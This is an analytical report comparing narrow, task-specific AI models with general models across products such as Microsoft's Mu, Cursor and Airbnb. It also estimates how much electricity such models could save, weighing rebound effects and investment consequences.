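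Microsoft first fine-tuned one of its Phi models for the Settings task, but it was too slow, though accurate enough. Its smaller model, Mu, responds in under 500 milliseconds. Microsoft calls Mu "nearly comparable" to a fine-tuned Phi model ten times its size, but Mu scored 0.738 on the Settings task and Phi scored 0.815. If those scores are shares of correct answers, Mu made about 40 per cent more mistakes. A faster but slightly less accurate model can still be the better choice when a user is waiting at a search box.

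Mu also took more work than the usual advice suggests. Microsoft trained it on hundreds of billions of tokens, distilled knowledge from Phi into it, and then fine-tuned it on 3.6 million examples, 36 times the upper end of Belcak and colleagues' rule of thumb. Mu still did poorly on very short requests, so Microsoft handles those with ordinary search.

Apple's devices load a different adapter onto one small general model for each narrow task, such as summarising or proofreading, which is cheaper than using a separate model for each. But in January 2025, Apple suspended its summaries of news notifications after the BBC complained that they had misreported its headlines. A model can reverse who did what even in a notification summary, which has a short input and a fixed form.

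In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. This doesn't mean Apple is giving up narrow models, since task-specific adapters also benefit from a better base model.

### Code editors

Code completion is the most heavily used narrow function with published figures. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the completion model in the code editor Cursor, which runs after every keystroke or cursor movement, handles over 400 million requests a day.

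The developers train it on what users accept. In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent. Cursor puts a new version into the editor, collects users' reactions and is ready for the next training step within two hours. A general model's supplier could not easily do this, because it does not see which suggestions users accept.

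The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users mainly gained fewer interruptions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate and three times the output speed for a new custom model in Copilot. Both companies compared a new narrow model with an older one, so neither result shows an advantage over a general model.

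Cursor built Composer 2, its model for longer programming tasks, from Kimi K2.5, a very large general model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued Kimi's training mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate sessions in the editor. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' work. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives scores of 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. Cursor's use of Kimi became widely known only after the launch.

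Its successor, Composer 2.5, costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Cursor found a request to Claude Opus 4.7 cost nearly ten times as much as one to Composer 2.5. It also reports that users accepted more of the code from expensive models. Outside testing gives some support to Cursor's claims, with the model ranking third on an index of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. On one public test, however, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 per cent, according to Cursor's *Composer*. GPT-6 Luna, which these tests do not include, now costs a fifth as much per token as Composer 2.5.

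SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the two companies are now training a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times as much computing power. On November 30 the editor became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The company still sells Composer 2.5 as its most price-efficient coding model.

### Moves towards general models

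Lease End, which helps people finance the purchase of cars they have leased, stopped using a narrow model after trying it in a live product. The fine-tuned model sorted the company's text-message conversations with customers into six categories, such as a request for a call now or later, a task that seemed ideal for fine-tuning. *Your Fine-Tuned Model Is Tech Debt* (Bjornn, 2026) describes a customer who replied "Sounds good" to a call arranged for Thursday and was told that the call was coming immediately.

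Correcting such a mistake took about a week. Training took only an hour, but the team also had to collect or generate examples, check their labels and make sure that old mistakes had not returned. The team therefore put off fixing less harmful mistakes until the next training run. Switching models wasn't easy either, even though the team owned its examples, because each model needed a different amount and format of data.

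The team rebuilt the application around general models with written instructions. A correction now takes less than an hour, including tests on past conversations. Each message costs more, but Bjornn reports better accuracy and a lower total cost because the team spends much less time on maintenance. He gives no figures for either, and newer models or the new software design may explain part of the improvement. Still, at thousands of messages a day, staff time would plausibly cost more than tokens.

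Microsoft, whose researchers built FLAME for Excel formulas, has relied on large general models for broader work in Office. In September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it later added Claude as an option in Excel's Agent Mode. Using large models for this work is consistent with the results of the spreadsheet tests. Microsoft makes both Mu and Agent Mode, which differ mainly in how open-ended their tasks are.

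### Chinese open models in American companies

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warn that American companies that run Chinese models themselves are coming to depend on them, as American companies once depended on cheap Huawei network equipment. The report attributes the models' spread to low cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. It also finds that the United States has no open alternative that matches their price and performance.

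The report examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses of Chinese open models. These are mostly general models, some of them very large, that a company can download and adapt. Some companies then specialise them, as Cursor did with Kimi.

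Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the summarising model as fine-tuned.

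That is about 7.5 million summaries a month, more than the 5.6 million standard meetings calculated earlier as the break-even point against a small general model, so Airbnb is one of the few companies that might save money by fine-tuning even at today's prices. But support cases are probably much shorter than an hour-long meeting, and the break-even number is higher for shorter texts.

DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. A company can become dependent even on an open model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

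### How much the accounts prove

Companies have more reason to publicise a successful replacement than an abandoned one. Fin and Salesforce sell the products that their articles praise. In *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026), an executive at the broadband company Calix, which plans to introduce a range of specialised network models in 2027, argues for such models but offers no measurements. Lease End is unusual in having made its reversal public, though a talk that attacks fine-tuning can also attract an audience. The House committees wanted to warn of a security risk and chose their three companies to illustrate it. Their usage figures come from the companies' answers to investigators, so they are more credible than advertising, but they don't measure how well the models work.

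The accounts also compare different things.

| Company and function | New model compared with | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, describing the problem | GPT-4.1, on live traffic | A cheaper closed general model; savings in dollars |
| Fin, writing answers | Several large general models | The base model and its exact size |
| Salesforce, choosing a topic | An unnamed frontier model | Costs; the small model before fine-tuning |
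| Microsoft, changing settings | A larger fine-tuned model | A general model with instructions only |
| Cursor, completing code | Its own previous model | A general model; size and cost |
| Lease End, sorting messages | Its own fine-tuned model | Accuracy and cost figures |

Only Fin's first test combines a live experiment with results for the same open model before and after fine-tuning. These cases show that narrow models can run reliably in large products. They are much weaker evidence that a narrow model was the cheapest option, because none includes a comparison with a current small general model given carefully written instructions.

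### Gartner's prediction and the meaning of usage

The research company Gartner (2025) predicted in April that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models, measured by "usage volume", a term the announcement does not define. Gartner attributed this to the variety of tasks in business and the need for greater accuracy. The announcement also counts retrieval, in which software looks up company documents and adds them to the prompt, as a way to create a specialised model, so a flagship model with access to a company's handbook could count as specialised.

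The unit of measurement could decide whether the prediction comes true. Suppose a customer-service product makes five calls to narrow models for each question, with 500 input tokens and 5 output tokens per call. It then sends 5,000 tokens to a flagship, which writes an answer of 300. At Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's prices for the narrow models and Claude Fable 5.2's for the flagship, the totals are:

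| Measure | Narrow models | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 1 |
| Tokens | 2,525 | 5,300 |
| Spending | 0.013 cents | 5.2 cents |

This product already exceeds Gartner's ratio when measured by calls, but the flagship leads by two to one in tokens and by 400 to one in spending. Products like Fin's and Salesforce's, which combine one large model with several small ones, probably meet the prediction if only calls count. Cursor's 400 million daily completion requests would also make up a large share of such a count, although each one is short.

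No public figures cover all the models that companies use. The committees found that much of the use of Chinese open models is hard to track, and spending figures miss part of it because Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the models' developers. In a study of about 100 trillion tokens published in December 2025, OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many suppliers, found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share among open models. This is evidence against a general shift to small models, but the study leaves out narrow models that companies run on their own servers or on their customers' laptops.

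## Estimates of total electricity use and demand for computing

Narrow models change the world's electricity use only to the extent that the work they take over matters in the total:

total saving = share of energy that narrow models can take over × saving on that share

Suppose application functions account for 20 per cent of the energy AI uses, and narrow models can do the same work with a tenth of the energy. Switching all these functions to narrow models would cut AI's total energy use by 18 per cent (0.20 × 0.90). If people and software then called the functions ten times as often, energy use would return to its original level.

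Making the narrow models even more efficient would hardly increase the savings, since models that used no energy would save only 20 per cent. The savings depend mostly on the share of energy use that narrow models replace. Nobody has measured this share, and 20 per cent is probably far too high for short functions such as meeting summaries.

### Electricity use by data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world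 consumption. In November it again warned that their demand could double by then, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is growing faster. It rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA: AI Data Center Energy Demand Jumped 50% in 2025* gives the agency's 2030 figure as about 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. These figures are only a rough measure of AI's electricity use, because ordinary data centres run some models too.

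An 18 per cent saving on 155 TWh is 28 TWh, or 0.1 per cent of the world's electricity. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50 per cent a year, the growth would cancel the saving in six months. At the slower pace the IEA projects, it would take 11 months.

Recent trends also give little reason to expect efficiency alone to lower total electricity use. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet total consumption has kept rising. The agency calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. Video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the projected growth in AI's energy use to new uses like these.

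### Training, research and inference

Narrow models rarely remove the need to train a general model, so the saving depends on how computing is divided between training and inference. There is little public evidence on this. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its estimate of worldwide savings that inference takes 60 per cent of AI's energy. The figure comes from a 2022 paper published before ChatGPT was released.

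Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and training. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Electricity use may divide differently from spending. The IEA reports that major suppliers' revenue rose fivefold in a year, so the share of inference may also have grown since 2024.

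To reach the 20 per cent of AI's energy in the example, application functions would have to account for a third of inference energy if inference takes 60 per cent of the total, or two thirds if it takes 30 per cent.

### The share of application functions

Multiplying the energy per request by a generous number of requests gives roughly the most energy these functions could use. The table assumes 250 working days a year. The volumes for meetings and workbooks are deliberately high guesses, and the volume for code completions is the one Cursor reported for its editor.

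| Function | Volume | Energy each | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries, large general model | 1 billion per working day | 2.4 Wh | 0.6 TWh |
| Meeting summaries, narrow model on a shared server | 1 billion per working day | 0.17 Wh | 0.04 TWh |
| Code completions in Cursor | 400 million a day | 0.3 Wh, as for a short chat | 0.04 TWh |
| Workbook tasks done by an agent | 100 million per working day | 190 Wh | 4.8 TWh |

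Processing a billion hour-long meetings a day would use 0.4 per cent of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Narrow models could save nearly all of that, but the total would hardly change. A tenth as many workbook tasks would use eight times as much energy, but those are the tasks that narrow models are least able to do.

Google's token counts suggest a similar scale. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products in May 2026, 330 times as many as two years earlier. At 53 Wh per million tokens, Hausfather's average for his coding agent, that would take about 2 TWh a year. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. Hausfather's average may be too low for Google because most of his tokens were reread from a cache, which takes less energy than processing new ones. It may also be too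 high, because Google uses small models for much of its work. Application functions would account for only part of these tokens.

Many functions also run on cheap models already. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied requests sent through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, but people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. When the models are ranked by ability and weighted by tokens, even the one at the 90th percentile is well below the best available. Replacing one of these cheaper models with a narrow model saves much less than replacing a flagship.

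As agents and reasoning grow, functions' share of electricity use falls further. If functions used 20 per cent of the 155 TWh in 2025, or 31 TWh, and their use stayed constant while the total tripled by 2030, they would then account for less than 7 per cent. Narrow models could save 6 per cent of the total instead of 18. The share could fall less if narrow models took over closed steps within agents' work, as Belcak and colleagues propose, but nobody has measured how much of an agent's energy such steps use.

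### A worldwide estimate

Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated how much electricity the world would save if people used smaller models for the same tasks. Their calculation covers images, sound and numerical data as well as text.

1. They selected tasks with more than 100 million model downloads on Hugging Face, which together make up about 97 per cent of the site's downloads. They also looked at mathematics and code separately.
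2. For each task, they took a public benchmark and found the model with the best score. They then looked for an efficient alternative, the model with the highest score per parameter among those within 5 per cent of the best. For some tasks no model came that close, so they accepted a larger loss.
3. They measured the energy of these models where their hardware could run them, and estimated the rest from the number of parameters.
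4. They used monthly downloads to estimate how much people use each model. For closed models such as GPT-4, they used visits to the supplier's website.
5. They assumed that everyone who used a model larger than the efficient one would switch to it, and that everyone else would stay where they were.

The table compares the best and the efficient model for six of the tasks. The scores use a different scale for each task.

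| Task | Parameters, best and efficient | Score, best and efficient | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from past data | 14 million, 0.6 million | 0.6, 0.6 | 93% |
| Speech recognition | 1 billion, 73 million | 33.3, 29.5 | 81% |
| Translation | 11 billion, 738 million | 32.1, 32.0 | 75% |
| Writing code | 33 billion, 7 billion | 55.8, 55.1 | 64% |
| Text classification | 8 billion, 435 million | 90.4, 86.7 | 55% |
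| Mathematical reasoning | 14 billion, 7 billion | 22.3, 18.2 | 36% |

On average, the efficient models used 65.8 per cent less energy than the best models and scored 3.9 per cent lower. The worldwide saving would be smaller, averaging 27.8 per cent and ranging from 1 to 98 per cent by task, because many people already use models that need less energy than the best one. Average quality would rise by 4 per cent, since some popular models are larger and worse than the efficient choice. If everyone switched to the best model instead, energy use would rise by 111 per cent. Such a switch seems unlikely because much of the demand in Demirer and colleagues' data goes to models well below the frontier.

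The 27.8 per cent saving equals 31.9 TWh worldwide in 2025, about the annual output of five nuclear reactors, and 106 TWh in 2028. The calculation covers only inference, although the paper's abstract describes the result as a reduction in AI's energy use. With inference at 60 per cent of AI's energy use, the saving would be about 17 per cent of the total. The worldwide figure relies on a March 2024 forecast by the research company SemiAnalysis. Applying the same two percentages to the 155 TWh implied by the IEA's projection gives a saving of about 26 TWh.

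Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and send it a billion requests, while a developer's testing software may download the same model every night and hardly use it. Adding website visits for closed models to download counts mixes two different units. Visits also leave out requests that other companies' software sends directly to the supplier, which is how functions inside applications use these models.

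Da Silva Barros and colleagues weight each task's percentage saving by its downloads, but estimating the total energy saved requires weighting by energy use. Suppose two tasks have equal downloads, but one uses 1 unit of energy and the other 99. Saving 80 per cent on the small task and 10 per cent on the large one gives an average of 45 per cent when weighted by downloads, but the actual saving is 10.7 per cent. Hugging Face has very many downloads of small models that classify text, so the error could be large, though its direction depends on which tasks use the most energy.

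Model size predicts energy use better than download counts predict how much a model is used, but it is still a rough guide. For text generation, the best model has about nine times as many parameters as the efficient one and used 4.4 times as much energy. For text classification, an 18-fold difference in size gave only a 2.2-fold difference in energy. The fitted curve cannot account for batching, mixture-of-experts models or reasoning.

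The estimate also provides little evidence about specialisation. The efficient choice for text generation, InternLM2.5-7B, is a small general model. The speech recognisers are already narrow, so the saving there comes from replacing a large narrow model with a smaller one. That result matters for the transcription step of a meeting function, because speech recognition was one of two tasks where the worldwide saving exceeded 80 per cent. It also had the largest loss of quality, 5.7 per cent, and a summary cannot correct a wrong name or figure in the transcript. The study used only existing models, so it doesn't show what narrow models made for particular functions could add.

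### The rebound effect

All these estimates hold the number of requests constant. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would lead factories to install more engines. The technology industry revived his argument when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost chatbot, according to Northeastern University's *What is Jevons Paradox?* Economists call the increase in use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect. For example, when cars use less fuel, each mile costs less, so people drive further, and some buy a second car or a bigger one (Michigan Public, 2025). The extra use generally cancels only part of the saving. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which total consumption rises.

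The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price of a request falls by a factor of *k* and the elasticity is *ε*, use rises by a factor of *k*^*ε*. If the energy per request falls by the same factor, then

new energy use ÷ old energy use = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

The saving falls to zero at an elasticity of 1. The table shows the formula's results for an example in which functions that use 20 per cent of AI's energy become ten times as efficient.

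| Elasticity | Use of the functions rises | Change in AI's total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | −18% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | −14% |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 1.2 | 16 times | +12% |
| 1.6 | 40 times | +60% |

However, price and energy per request can fall by different amounts. If energy per request falls tenfold, increased use cancels the saving at an elasticity of 3.3 when the price halves, but at only 0.5 when the price falls a hundredfold. Moving meeting summaries from a flagship to a cheap model is closer to the second case, since the price falls by a factor of 80 or more and the energy by perhaps 14. Moving them from a small general model to a narrow one of the same size saves little or no energy, so any extra use it encourages would add to the total.

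### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above 1, which they think leaves "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". Their most credible test measures how each company's traffic responds to day-to-day changes in its prices for open models that several companies serve. Some of that response comes from customers switching supplier, so demand in the whole market should respond less. Over several years it could respond more, because developers would have time to build products that are too expensive today. The researchers also warn that they cannot fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

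In OpenRouter's own figures for 2026, token use responded much more strongly to price early in the year. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16. Between early January and mid-November, the average price per token fell by 83 per cent, paid token use grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold. In the latest four weeks, token use was still 39 per cent higher than in the previous four, but spending had stopped growing.

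The reported elasticity is approaching 1, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes it as falling ever closer to zero. At 1, customers spend all the savings from a price cut on more tokens, so the rebound in energy use is complete if energy per token and price fall together. An elasticity near zero would mean that cheaper tokens led to little or no extra use.

The OpenRouter measure is not a true elasticity either, because token use would have grown in 2026 even at constant prices as models improved and more companies adopted them. The figures also leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from laboratories. They count tokens rather than energy, and small models use less energy per token than large ones, so energy use could have grown much more slowly than token use if customers moved to smaller models.

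*GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* examines a cleaner test, a temporary discount on Terra and Luna, two of OpenAI's cheaper models. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and about three quarters of the gain came from other companies' models. Shares don't measure growth in total use, because they always add up to 100 per cent. But the result shows that a single model's sales can respond strongly to price without a matching rise in total demand.

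In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that company spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although token prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. Later data from Ramp, a business payments company, show growth slowing. The Chinese finance column 资本记事 (2026) reports in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* that token spending rose by 42 per cent in July, by 1.5 per cent in August and September combined, and by 1.65 per cent in October. The biggest 1 per cent of customers, who account for four fifths of the spending, were the first to stop increasing theirs.

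*Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that token use among Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Stalled spending therefore does not show that electricity use has stalled.

### Replies to the rebound argument

Dubach explains why AI use might grow only in proportion to the price cut. In one example, a bank has approved $2 million for AI to review contracts, and its supplier then cuts prices tenfold. The bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations would struggle to argue that a lower price justifies a bigger budget. Dubach also gives a counterargument, that nearly free tokens lead developers to build different products, such as agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task.

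Many application functions are used only as often as people need them. Cheaper summaries do not lead to more meetings, and a formula needs repairing only when it is broken. But software can also run a function without being asked, as Cursor does after every keystroke. A video-call service that now summarises meetings on request could summarise every meeting, including those whose summaries nobody will read. Users pay nothing extra for this automatic use, so only the cost to the software maker limits it.

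In Newsweek, Gabriel Snyder disputes how investors use Jevons. As Mills summarises the article, Jevons worried about how long Britain could keep its advantage once its cheap coal became more expensive and its competitors caught up. Snyder argues that demand can keep growing while the profits go to companies that use AI instead of those that sell computing. This answers only the financial argument, since electricity use may still grow if demand does.

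In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that technical efficiency cannot guarantee a lower total environmental impact, because the result also depends on business incentives, regulation and social habits. They say researchers therefore need to combine measurements of AI's direct emissions with economic and social analysis. Their argument gives a reason to doubt any estimate of savings that assumes constant use, but they provide no elasticity to replace that assumption.

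A shortage of supply can also produce a complete rebound, whatever the long-run elasticity. The IEA has kept its projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite booming investment, because grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips are scarce. While customers are waiting for capacity, a supplier that no longer needs a chip for summarising meetings can rent it to someone else the same day. The chip then does more work but uses about as much electricity as before. Narrow models would lower electricity use only once suppliers had spare chips, or if lower demand led them to build fewer data centres.

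### Consequences for investment

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Dubach. Short application functions justify very little of that investment. Open models handle 19 per cent of the tokens that companies use but receive 4 per cent of the spending, which suggests that cheap, routine work brings in little money. Dubach argues that the investments can pay off only if AI suppliers receive money that companies now spend on labour, which depends much more on agents and difficult work than on meeting summaries.

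Makers of data-centre chips would lose sales if cheaper models reduced the total amount of computing, and gain sales if the elasticity were well above 1. In August, Tunguz quoted the heads of Alphabet and Amazon as saying that they could not meet demand. By late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. 资本记事 reports that SpaceX, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, had cut the rent for small clusters of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. New chips due in 2027 explain part of the fall in rents, so the fall is not evidence that narrow models have reduced demand.

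Cloud companies that own such chips have the most to lose from falling rents, because they have already paid for the chips. Those that help customers adapt and run open models could gain. In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times discussion from July 2026 that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor (2026) suggest that the new winners may be companies that build and maintain custom models for others. They expect a widespread move to such models to hurt Anthropic and OpenAI and help businesses with enough technical staff of their own.

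In the first of Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor's two examples, the legal AI company Harvey and Fireworks AI trained the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 on legal tasks. Its results improved by about 40 per cent and matched leading models at an eleventh of the cost, but Anthropic had released a better Opus model days before they published. In the second, the investment firm Bridgewater worked with Thinking Machines to train a model on how its own investors solve problems. Accuracy had stayed below 80 per cent with written instructions. The trained model reached 85 per cent, making about 30 per cent fewer errors than leading models at a fourteenth of the cost. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead may last longer because it depends on knowledge that no outside laboratory has.

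Bridgewater's narrow model is still large. It is based on a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, which needs data-centre chips. If other companies follow its example, AI laboratories could lose customers while chip makers and cloud companies keep theirs.

AI laboratories also lose revenue when they cut their own prices. Anthropic estimated in its stock-market filing that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, according to 资本记事, although Tunguz reports from the same filing that its sales grew 13.6-fold. The revenue lost if narrow models took over meeting summaries would be small by comparison.

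Device makers would gain if functions moved to laptops and phones, because customers would have a reason to buy machines with more memory and faster AI chips. Electricity use would also shift to those devices. At 1 Wh each, processing a billion meetings per working day on laptops would use 0.25 TWh a year, more than processing them on shared servers. Data-centre figures would not include this electricity, so reported data-centre consumption could fall while total consumption rose.
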